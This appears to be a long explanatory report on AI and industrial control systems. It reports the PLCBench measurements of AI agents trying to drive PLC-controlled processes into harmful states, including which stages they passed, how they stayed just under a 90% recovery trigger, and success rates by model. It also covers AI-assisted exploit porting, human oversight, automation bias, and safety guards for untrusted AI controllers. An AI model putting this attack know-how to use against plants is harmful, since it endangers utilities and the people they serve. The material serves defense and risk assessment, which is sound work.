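An attacker who reaches a controller may still fail to cause damage. A PLC may overwrite a false value on its next cycle, and opening a valve may have no effect if the pump upstream is off. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) measured how often AI agents could get from network access to a harmful physical condition. The researchers connected four commercial PLCs from different manufacturers to simulated processes: a single tank, a heater, a tank with level and temperature control, and four linked tanks. Each agent started with a network connection to the PLC, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as keeping the tank above 85% full. It had to work out how to communicate with the PLC and which values mattered. It had 100 actions and an hour, and succeeded if the harmful condition lasted 30 seconds.

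Five models made 48 attempts each.

| Stage | Runs that reached it, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Found the PLC's service | 191 |
| Read valid data from the PLC | 142 |
| Wrote a value that the PLC accepted | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Held the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful condition for 30 seconds | 75 |

The overall success rate was 31%, but half the successes came from GPT-5.5, which succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts. The other four models had between 5 and 15 successes each.

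Most failures came at two points. In 98 runs, the agent never got usable data from the PLC. Nearly all of these involved two of the four controllers, whose communication methods were harder to use without the right settings. This offers little protection, because all 60 agents got through to the process when Zhou and colleagues replaced the four PLCs with a software version that used one common method. In another 62 runs, an agent changed a value that mattered but could not sustain the effect, because the control logic or the physics of the process counteracted the change. The four linked tanks were the hardest target. On the two easier controllers, models other than GPT-5.5 succeeded in 15 of 24 attempts on the single tank and 3 of 24 on the linked tanks.

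When Zhou and colleagues let the agents see additional measurements from inside the process, the share that turned a relevant change into the full harmful condition rose from 44% to 64%. The test used live data, so it doesn't directly measure how useful a stolen archive would be, but it supports the concern about sharing plant data widely. It also suggests that a supplier who needs detailed readings should not automatically get permission to write values too.

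The built-in protections left gaps. In the single-tank test, the automatic recovery started when the tank was 90% full, but the agents only had to keep it above 85%, so they could succeed without triggering the recovery. The town's tank has a similar gap, since its float switch acts only at 3.8 metres. Engineers set such limits to prevent disasters, and a tank at 3.7 metres is not a disaster. The 31% also needs careful reading, because 30 seconds at a high level in a simulated tank is undesirable but may cause no damage.

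At a 31% success rate, agents working on the 75 controllers compromised in the Unitronics attacks would achieve a sustained effect on about 23 of them, and at GPT-5.5's rate on about 59. The human attackers in 2023 mostly changed what was on the screen. This comparison favors the agents, because Zhou and colleagues' PLCs accepted changes freely and no operator was watching, whereas staff at Aliquippa noticed the attack and switched to manual control.

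Attackers may also want only to disable equipment, which is simpler than controlling it precisely. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack from one model of PLC to another. The work took hours, cost hundreds of dollars and left the PLC permanently unusable. That would be a failure for someone trying to take over a process, but it would have suited the attackers in Poland, who used their access to wipe devices.

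### Who gains most

Anyone can rent a leading model, but its supplier can monitor how customers use it and block some requests. Suppliers can't do this with open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. It therefore matters how capable these models are, and the evidence conflicts. The security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against water and power systems. According to Yeni Şafak, Frenos says that three leading commercial models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, while the best open-weight model did so in 36%. The models worked from information that Frenos supplied and sometimes assumed access they did not have, so the scores measure only planning on paper. On general hacking tasks, AISI found a smaller gap than in 2025, when open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones. But it does not know whether they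 will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, and AISI notes that some already report significant advances. In an office, this may well offset the attackers' advantage. It helps a plant less, because the operator still has to wait for the next planned outage to install a fix. Changing a default password or removing a controller from the internet usually needs no outage, and these measures would have blocked several of the attacks described above.

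### How often attacks cause physical harm

Ginter and colleagues counted 57 publicly known, deliberate cyberattacks worldwide in 2025 that stopped production, damaged equipment or disrupted transport, down from 76 in 2024. Ginter works for Waterfall, which sells one-way gateways and other protection for industrial networks, but the report lists every incident so that readers can check the count.

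The 57 attacks include some that disabled only office computers, if a factory then had to stop, and one in which a ship ran aground because its satellite navigation was jammed. Most of the attacks were probably ransomware. Only 7 hit oil and gas, water, electricity or mining and metals, and another 14 hit transport. But the count leaves out the attack on Polish wind and solar sites because the power stayed on, and many victims never disclose what happened. Ginter and colleagues say that their count is certainly too low.

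They also highlight a doubling of attacks by governments and political activists. Dale Peterson, in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025* (2026), points out that the rise was from 7 to 14, and argues that the total has stayed very small and largely unchanged since 2022. He is right that one year's change in such small numbers shows little. The attacks in 2026 may be worse. Help Net Security reports that over six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and stopped a British gas-turbine power plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI.

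Paddy Harrington, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told TechTarget that criminal gangs have little reason to cause physical harm, because they want money and injuring people is bad for business. Alissa Irei, who wrote the article, adds that fear of retaliation probably restrains governments too. AI changes neither motive. But the activists who attacked the Norwegian dam already wanted a physical effect, and they chose a system that was easy to reach. Attackers like them stand to gain the most from a model that can explain an unfamiliar controller.

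The public record may not show when that happens. For 65% of the 2025 incidents, published accounts did not explain how the attack interfered with physical operations, and Ginter and colleagues have stopped reporting trends on this. A water company therefore can't use these counts to learn whether intruders usually get in through a smart device, a supplier's login or an AI service.

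## Does a human in the loop make it safe?

People who defend a plant's use of AI usually say that a person is still in charge, whether the AI goes wrong by itself or an intruder misleads it. That can mean three things. Under approval, the AI proposes an action and nothing happens until a person accepts it. Only this is strictly a human in the loop. Under supervision, which engineers often call a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under notification, a person learns what the AI did from a log or a daily report and can only correct the result. People debating human judgement over weapons make much the same distinctions.

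Plants move between approval, supervision and notification. Google's cooling system went from approval to supervision because its operators found the advice too laborious to carry out. Supervision can also turn into notification without anyone deciding it should, for example when the person meant to watch the tank has 40 other screens to look at.

People cannot supervise an AI system's commands if they don't know it can send them, and many companies don't know whether theirs can. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a* (2026) reports a SANS survey in which 26% of the AI deployments in operation could write data or commands back to control systems. For another 26%, respondents were unsure. Such a system usually combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and SANS found that none of the three providers documents whether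 the combination can send commands.

### Is there time to step in?

A supervisor is useful only if they can finish intervening before the damage is done:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{act}} < \frac{\text{margin}}{\text{rate of change}}$$

Suppose an operator needs five minutes to notice, diagnose and act. The town's tank, at its setpoint of 3 metres, has 1 metre to spare before it overflows. If the inlet valve sticks open and the level rises by 0.02 metres a minute, the operator has 50 minutes, ten times what they need. If a grid's frequency is falling by 0.5 Hz a second, it drops by 1 Hz in two seconds, which is enough to start automatically disconnecting customers. No operator can notice, diagnose and act in that time. Requiring the operator's approval would not help either, because the correct response would also have to wait for them.

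CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI when no human is in the loop. For a fast process, this effectively means keeping AI out of active control, since no person could approve its commands in time.

Five minutes is also optimistic for the tank, because it assumes that somebody is looking. An operator who checks that screen once an hour could take 60 minutes to notice, and the tank overflows in 50. Diagnosis also takes longer for someone who has not been running the process. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who control a plant by hand may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it is doing. If a supervisor needs that half hour first, the response takes 35 minutes, which is quick enough for the tank but would be too slow if the water rose twice as fast.

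A controller can also hide the start of a fault. Suppose the tank begins to leak. The controller opens the inlet valve further to make up the loss, so the level stays at 3 metres and the screen looks normal. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can't compensate any further, and if the leak is still growing, the level starts to fall. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also check for unusual movements of this kind, such as a valve that is further open than the demand explains.

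### What automation leaves for people to do

Bainbridge's main argument is that once designers have automated everything they know how to automate, operators are left to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary running because something is already wrong, but operators used to acquire that skill through the ordinary running that is now automated. A once-experienced operator who takes over after a long break may overcorrect and make the process swing, then struggle to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own handling.

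Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments published in 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Some plants make operators log readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The third, more basic problem is that a company installs an automatic controller because the controller decides faster than a person or takes more into account, and then asks a person to check its decisions. The person can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable, and a better strategy and a fault can both look unfamiliar. The operators at Yokkaichi were in this position when they phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI.

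Bainbridge's remedy was for the computer to make decisions with methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if other methods are technically more efficient. This is hard to achieve with a learned controller that compares 100,000 combinations of settings every five minutes. CISA considers it an open question whether tools meant to explain AI decisions are good enough for OT.

Her paper is an argument based on earlier studies, most of them about aircraft and process plants of the 1970s, and contains no new experiment. Some of her predictions have since been tested.

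### Do people catch the AI's mistakes?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Most of the good experiments on it come from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

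| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose that an AI's advice to a plant is wrong 2% of the time and that the plant's operators catch errors as well as the very experienced radiologists did. They would let through 54.5% of the bad advice, so about 1.1% of approved actions would be wrong. With inexperienced operators, the figure would be 1.6%. Both rates are better than 2%, but far worse than engineers expect of a safety system.

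Other experiments have found similar but less dramatic effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that explaining the AI's recommendation does not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes increases trust in a wrong recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, cites a meta-analysis of older decision aids in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%, a far smaller effect than Dratsch and colleagues found. Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes the bias worse, which matters because operators have little time in an emergency.

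The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. In a plant, an operator can accept a setpoint with one click, but checking it may take a phone call to the pumping station.

There is good evidence on the other side. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who are paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. The evidence of bias was much weaker when participants were experts doing something like their real job, as they were in all four studies that found none. The mammogram experiment is an exception. It found bias in radiologists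 reading mammograms, though they used an invented product that was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found automation bias rates of only 3.9% in one group and 9.0% in the other. Participants made their own identification before the AI advised them, which may have protected them by giving them an answer to compare with the advice. The experiment measured only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they would notice a problem that the AI had missed, which is the more common worry in a control room.

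None of these experiments used plant operators. Operators know their plant well and have to live with the result, so they would probably do better than online workers. But a real AI would be right for months at a time, and Bainbridge expected people to stop checking a system that had run acceptably for a long time.

### When almost every alarm is false

If people can't watch a steady screen for long, they need an alarm to alert them when something requires their attention. AI suppliers offer detectors that learn what normal readings look like and flag any that differ. Suppose one of these detectors catches 99% of faults, wrongly flags 1% of healthy readings, and monitors a pump where one reading in 10,000 comes from a real fault.

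A million readings contain 100 faulty ones, of which the detector flags 99. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy ones, which is 9,999. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 1\%.$$

If only one reading in 10,000 is a fault, a detector that classifies 99% of both healthy and faulty readings correctly will still be wrong about 99 times out of 100 when it raises an alarm. Healthy readings are so common that the 1% it misclassifies far outnumber the real faults.

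If the detector takes one reading a minute, it raises about 14 alarms a day, of which about one a week is real. With 20 pumps there are 288 alarms a day, or one every five minutes. An operator who spent five minutes on each would do nothing else. An operator who dismissed them all unread would be right 99% of the time, but would miss almost three real faults a day. Most people would drift towards dismissing them, and calling this carelessness would be unfair. CISA says that operators should compare a system's false positives with the base rate of real events.

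Making the detector more sensitive barely helps, because even if it caught every fault, still only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If two detectors had to agree, and their errors were independent, they would wrongly flag only one healthy reading in 10,000 and still catch 98% of faults, so about half the alarms would be real. But two models trained on the same records would not make independent errors, so a plant would do better to pair the AI with a different kind of device, such as a vibration switch.

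### Losing the ability to take over

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would lack. Evidence from aviation partly supports her. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less automation than they were used to. Their hand flying was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the thinking, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A similar result for plants would be bad news, because the difficult part of running a plant by hand is knowing which valve to turn.

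AI that only gives advice may also erode skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall, but the doctors were experienced and the fall appeared within months.

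The best figure for plants comes from another SANS survey, reported in Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). Of the 696 respondents, only 15% said that staff could keep critical processes producing safely by hand for longer than two days if the central control systems were down. About a third (34%) thought they could manage this in part, and 40% were unsure. Every security chief who answered a smaller companion survey expected the plant to keep running if its office IT failed completely, and 62% were counting on manual control to do it.

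The two groups may have different failures in mind. It is also unclear how much the 696 know about running a plant. Help Net Security describes them as the people who would work the manual controls, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* calls them IT and security professionals, who might well not know how to run one. SANS did not ask whether AI had caused the weakness, and most of these plants probably lost their manual skills to ordinary automation. In a similar 2023 survey, SANS found that 56% of organisations had a documented plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident and had exercised it. The questions differ too much to show a decline, and an organisation with a plan could still run out of trained people on the second day.

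Manual control is not always the first fallback. If the AI fails, the PLC's ordinary logic can take over without anyone having to turn a valve. This is true of the Trane sites and Google's data centres, but less so of the two valves at Yokkaichi, and this fallback is unavailable anywhere an intruder has disabled the PLCs along with the AI.

### Where a person still helps

Human approval makes the most sense for actions that are slow, rare and hard to undo, such as draining a reservoir for repairs, loading new logic into a PLC or restarting a plant after a shutdown. Waiting an hour for a second opinion does little harm, and the reviewer sees perhaps one such request a week, so their attention has not worn out. A mistaken approval can't be corrected later, so even an imperfect check is worth having. Michael Hoffman, who wrote SANS's report on AI threats, recommends that a person sign off on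 safety-related changes.

Routine setpoint changes, by contrast, can be too frequent for an operator to check each one properly. The AI at the Trane sites made 288 decisions a day. An operator who spent two minutes on each would need more than nine and a half hours, and would almost certainly start approving them without checking. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. For changes like these, supervision with a good alarm is more honest than approval, which would imply checks that operators probably aren't making.

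The experiments suggest that approval may work better if operators write down their own setpoint before seeing the AI's. The screen with the approval button could also show the evidence needed for the check, including a reading that the AI doesn't use. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they then stop trusting the system.

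Practice can preserve skill with only a small loss of the AI's benefit. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impractical. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but teaching fast reactions requires an accurate one. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she thought that training should teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. If an AI saves 10% of a plant's energy and the staff switch it off for one of the 21 eight-hour shifts each week, the saving falls to about 9.5%, provided that they run the plant as well as the old controller did. With four or five crews taking turns, each would practise about once a month.

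The drills have to include plant staff as well as IT security staff. Security chiefs surveyed by SANS said that their exercises for industrial incidents required IT security staff in 83% of cases, but plant managers and frontline operators in only 58%. Among organisations that test their plans every year and build OT into them, 46% said they could restart their most critical site within a day, against 27% of all respondents. Both figures are the organisations' own estimates, and a well-run company is more likely both to hold drills and to recover fast, so the drills may explain only part of the difference.

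## Can engineering limits contain a controller that cannot be trusted?

Engineers can limit what an AI's commands do to the plant even when operators can't check every command and nobody can test the AI in every situation. In the usual design, a complex controller, perhaps a neural network, looks for the cheapest way to run the process, and a much simpler component checks its commands against a few limits and overrides them when necessary. Engineers then need to prove only the simple component correct. *S3A* (2012), a paper on protecting control systems from malware, describes this as "using simplicity to control complexity".

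Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the check doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. This would help a plant whose AI supplier replaces the model every few months, because the safety evidence would rest on a guard that stayed the same. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a guard.

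### Switching to a proven controller

The oldest version of the idea is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) presents as a design for process control. It has a high-performance controller, a second controller that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that chooses which one drives the equipment. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the decision module can also switch back to the high-performance controller once the process is safe and stable again.

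The difficult part is deciding when to switch to the proven controller. Take a larger tank than the town's, with a floor area of 50 square metres and water that must never rise above 10 metres. Customers draw 20 cubic metres a minute, and an AI controls an inlet valve that can deliver 40. When the proven controller takes over, it closes the valve, which takes two minutes, and later holds the level at 8 metres with ordinary PID control.

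With the valve fully open, the water rises by 20/50 = 0.4 metres a minute. After the switch, it rises another 0.2 metres over the next minute, until the inflow has dropped to 20. A tank at 9.9 metres with the valve open is therefore within its limit but certain to pass it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the proven controller can keep the plant within its limits from then on. With the valve open, this tank is recoverable only up to 9.8 metres.

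The decision module also needs a margin for the time between its checks. If it checks once a minute, the level can rise 0.4 metres before the next check, so it has to switch at 9.4 metres. Checking every second would raise the switching point to almost 9.8 metres and let the AI use more of the tank.

Switching back to the AI too early causes what Hobbs and colleagues call chatter. If the AI tends to fill the tank, it regains control just below 9.4 metres, raises the level and loses control again, and the repeated switching wears out the valve. The decision module can avoid this by waiting to return control until the level has fallen to 8.5 metres or an operator has found out what happened.

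The automatic handover at the Trane sites was a looser version of Simplex, because the old rules took over only after the AI had broken a constraint by more than a set tolerance. Allowing a violation first is acceptable when the chilled water is a degree too warm, but not when a tank is about to overflow.

### Trimming the command

A safety filter leaves the AI in charge and changes its command as little as possible. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the mathematics. An engineer first writes a function $h(x)$ of the plant's state $x$ that is zero or more when the plant is safe and negative when it isn't. The safe set is every state with $h(x) \ge 0$. For the tank, $h$ is 10 minus the level in metres, which is the room left. The barrier condition then limits how fast $h$ may fall. In its simplest form it is

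$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma\, h,$$

where $\gamma$ is a rate constant that the engineer chooses. The less room is left, the more slowly it may shrink, and when $h$ is zero it may not shrink at all. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) explains the condition informally as a ban on falling faster than an exponential curve. With $\gamma$ at 0.1 a minute, the room can halve no faster than about every seven minutes.

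Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one nearest to the AI's request:

$$u = \arg\min_{v} \; \lVert v - u_{\text{AI}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x, v) \ge -\gamma\, h(x).$$

Suppose the tank is at 9 metres, so $h = 1$, and the AI requests an inflow of 40. The room shrinks at (inflow − 20)/50 metres a minute, and the condition says this may be at most 0.1 × 1. The largest inflow allowed is therefore

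$$20 + 50 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 25 \text{ cubic metres a minute.}$$

The filter cuts the request from 40 to 25. A request for 22 would have passed unchanged.

| Level (metres) | Room left, $h$ | Largest inflow allowed (cubic metres a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 40, the most the valve can deliver |
| 9 | 1 | 25 |
| 9.8 | 0.2 | 21 |
| 10 | 0 | 20, the same as the outflow |
| 10.2 | −0.2 | 19 |

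Ames and colleagues note that if noise or an error in the model carries the plant out of the safe set, the condition drives it back in, as the last row illustrates.

This filter acts gently, but it can start to restrict the AI at 6 metres, whereas the Simplex design did not intervene until 9.4 metres. A larger $\gamma$ would let the AI fill the tank faster but require sharper cuts near the top, which a slow valve might be unable to make.

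For one valve, the filter is a single line of arithmetic that any PLC can run. For many commands at once, it has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, warn that general-purpose solvers don't directly limit the number of steps this takes, or distinguish a failed calculation from a case where no safe command exists. For problems with a single safety limit, their method needs at most two steps per command, so a plant with 12 commands would need at most 24.

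Researchers disagree about which design is smoother. Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters to avoid the chatter of Simplex, while Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list chattering among the drawbacks of filters. They criticize Simplex for giving the AI only as much freedom as engineers can prove safe. A plant would have to test its own design for both chattering and this restriction on the AI.

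### Wrong readings, wrong models and harms nobody listed

The mathematics guarantee safety for the measured water level, which may differ from the real one. Suppose the level is actually 9 metres but the sensor is stuck at 7. The filter calculates $h = 3$ and allows an inflow of 20 + 50 × 0.1 × 3 = 35 cubic metres a minute. The water rises by 0.3 metres a minute and passes the limit after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even though the filter is working as designed.

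Hobbs and colleagues recommend a separate monitor for failed or outdated sensor signals. The guard then needs a rule for what to do without a reading. Closing the inlet prevents an overflow, but with an outflow of 20 cubic metres a minute the tank would run dry in about 22 minutes. A second level sensor that works on a different principle is better than either closing the inlet or leaving it open.

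Errors in the filter's model of the plant have a similar effect. If the outflow meter reads 1 cubic metre a minute too high, the level can settle 0.2 metres above the limit. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves more generally that, under disturbances, the guarantee covers only a relaxed version of the safe set. An engineer who knows the size of the error can allow for it by lowering the filter's limit, here from 10 metres to 9.8. A large, sudden error is harder to allow for. If a big customer shuts off and the real outflow drops to 5 cubic metres a minute while the filter is still using 20, the level in a tank at 9 metres can pass 10 metres in under three minutes.

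Sometimes no command is safe. Suppose the treatment works upstream will flood unless it passes on at least 30 cubic metres a minute, but with the tank at 9 metres, the filter allows at most 25. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, develop tests that find such conflicts in advance for certain simple systems. Engineers can then plan a way out, such as an overflow pipe to a holding pond.

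A filter can also make a good controller behave badly. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses cases in which the controller and filter together settle at an unwanted operating point, cycle forever or drift away without limit. For example, a robot heading straight for a goal behind an obstacle may stop safely in front of the obstacle and never reach the goal.

A filter protects only against harms that someone has written down. The filter above would let the AI run the tank dry, and preventing that takes a second function that sets a minimum level.

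### Experience outside the control room

One striking success involved a human pilot. In May 2016 a student lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force had added less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS works much like Simplex. It continually predicts the path of one fixed recovery manoeuvre and takes over when that path would hit the ground.

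According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers ranked preventing collisions only third, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore let it act only when there were less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Plant operators will likewise look for a way to bypass a filter that cuts the flow for no good reason. A guard's own action can also do damage. Slamming a large valve shut sends a pressure surge along the pipe, which is a reason to let it take two minutes to close.

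Engineers have also used these designs in pacemakers, cars and walking robots, according to *S3A* and Ames and colleagues. Fewer of the published examples have a learned controller in charge. In Jäger and colleagues' work on mobile robots, Simplex kept the system safe when the researchers introduced faults and when they used a controller that had learned by imitating examples. The network-defence system by Jamshidi and colleagues applies the same principle to language models, and ran on physical gateways. A waterworks would still need its own trials, because a gateway can unblock traffic it blocked by mistake, but a pump that has run dry may need replacing.

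### Why testing the AI is not enough

A company might hope to skip the guard by running the AI long enough to show that it is safe. An annex to IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related control equipment, gives the amount of failure-free running that counts as evidence for each of the standard's four safety integrity levels, which are bands of acceptable failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces these amounts for equipment that works continuously.

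| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed, at 95% confidence | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 340 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million | 34,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion | 340,000 |

The hours follow from a short calculation. If a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that it runs for $T$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

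$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

Showing that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours therefore takes 3 million hours without one. The 840 hours at Yokkaichi show only that the rate was below about one in 280 hours. Even four years of continuous running without a dangerous failure would show only that the rate was below about one in 12,000 hours, which is far short of level 1.

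Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined ways to shorten the testing needed to show that software is as reliable as an airliner's, which may fail only about once in 10 billion hours. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Finding and fixing faults during testing didn't help much either. For one real program, they projected that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

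Testing faster than real time helps more when the process is slow. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that makes one decision a day, with each decision taking a tenth of a second to test, would need 1.3 years of testing, which they considered optimistic. For a plant, this testing would be done in simulation, and the result would be only as good as the simulation's treatment of rare events.

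Daniels and Tudor think the calculation itself is too generous, because software doesn't fail at a constant rate. A program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. Defenders of the statistics, such as Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood, reply that it is reasonable to treat failures as random because nobody knows when a program will meet an input that makes it fail. But Littlewood doesn't expect much from testing either. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, he concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

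Changing the software also restarts the count of failure-free hours unless engineers can show that the change doesn't matter. The Trane team retrained its model every day, so no version could build up more than 24 hours. A day without failures shows only that the failure rate is below one every eight hours.

A guard that acts only in emergencies is much easier to test. Its rating under the standard depends on how often it fails when called upon, and 300 correct responses are enough evidence for level 1, provided that the situations resemble real emergencies. An engineer can run the tank's decision rule through 300 simulated emergencies in minutes and can also check the rule by reading it, which is not possible for a neural network with millions of parameters.

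Official advice is cautious about using AI in the safety function itself. CISA and its partner agencies state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They also warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that current international AI standards mostly concern office IT. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. A 2024 ISO and IEC technical report, TR 5469, discusses both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, but it sets no requirements.

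### Limits on the network

A filter limits what a bad command can do, and the network determines who can send one. The basic way to restrict access is segmentation, in which engineers group equipment that needs similar protection into zones and let traffic pass between them only through a few controlled points. The water company could put its AI server in its own zone between the office and the control network, where it can read a copy of the historian but can't open a connection to a PLC. An intruder who took over the server would then face another barrier.

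A one-way link suits an AI that only advises. It is often an optical fibre with a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back whatever the software does. CISA also recommends a cheaper arrangement in which the plant pushes data out without giving anyone a standing connection in. Unlike the one-way fibre, this arrangement depends on correctly configured software, because the plant opens the connection itself.

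An AI that changes setpoints can run inside the plant, or it can run outside and send them in through a very narrow channel. For example, a small program in the plant could fetch a file from outside every five minutes and accept it only if it contains exactly 12 numbers, each within its permitted range. An intruder who controlled the supplier's computers couldn't log in to the plant's systems or install anything on them. The intruder could still send bad numbers, but the filter would limit the harm from them.

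Suppliers also ask for remote access to do maintenance. CISA advises plants to route new remote access through the controlled entry points they already have. An operator can open the connection when the supplier needs it and close it afterwards. This is less convenient for the supplier, and a fault at night may have to wait until someone at the plant can let the supplier in.

CISA tells operators to ask whether a product can run on the premises, or at least without continuous access to the supplier's cloud. Local operation keeps the AI working when the internet connection fails and keeps the plant's data on site. But the plant has to buy and maintain the computer, may have to use a smaller model, and gets improvements later. Isolation is also never complete, because a technician's laptop can carry malware past the firewalls.

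### A fallback that still works when needed

CISA advises plants to be able to return every AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control, and to set thresholds for doing so. The plant also needs a way to detect that the AI has stopped. If there is no filter and a failed connection leaves the inlet valve open at 40, a tank at 9 metres passes its limit in two and a half minutes. The usual protection is a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows the AI is still running. If the signal is missing for, say, 20 seconds, the old controller takes over.

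A heartbeat signal shows only that the software is running. It looks normal even if the AI is sending commands based on readings from an hour ago, so each command should include the time of the reading it is based on.

The fallback can deteriorate while nobody uses it. A PID controller tuned five years ago may no longer work well if the company has since replaced pumps or pipes. The alternate-day trials at the Trane sites happened to avoid this because they used the fallback every other day. Elsewhere, the company could run on the fallback for one quiet day a month, which would give up little of the saving and could reveal a fault.

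The fallback also has to keep working through whatever disabled the AI. A backup controller in the same cloud is useless when the connection fails, and if an intruder had altered a PLC, staff would have to restore it before relying on it. CISA recommends maintaining a known good state, so that staff can tell when to restore the system from a backup. Keeping the backup offline puts it out of an intruder's reach.

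### When the guard fails together with the AI

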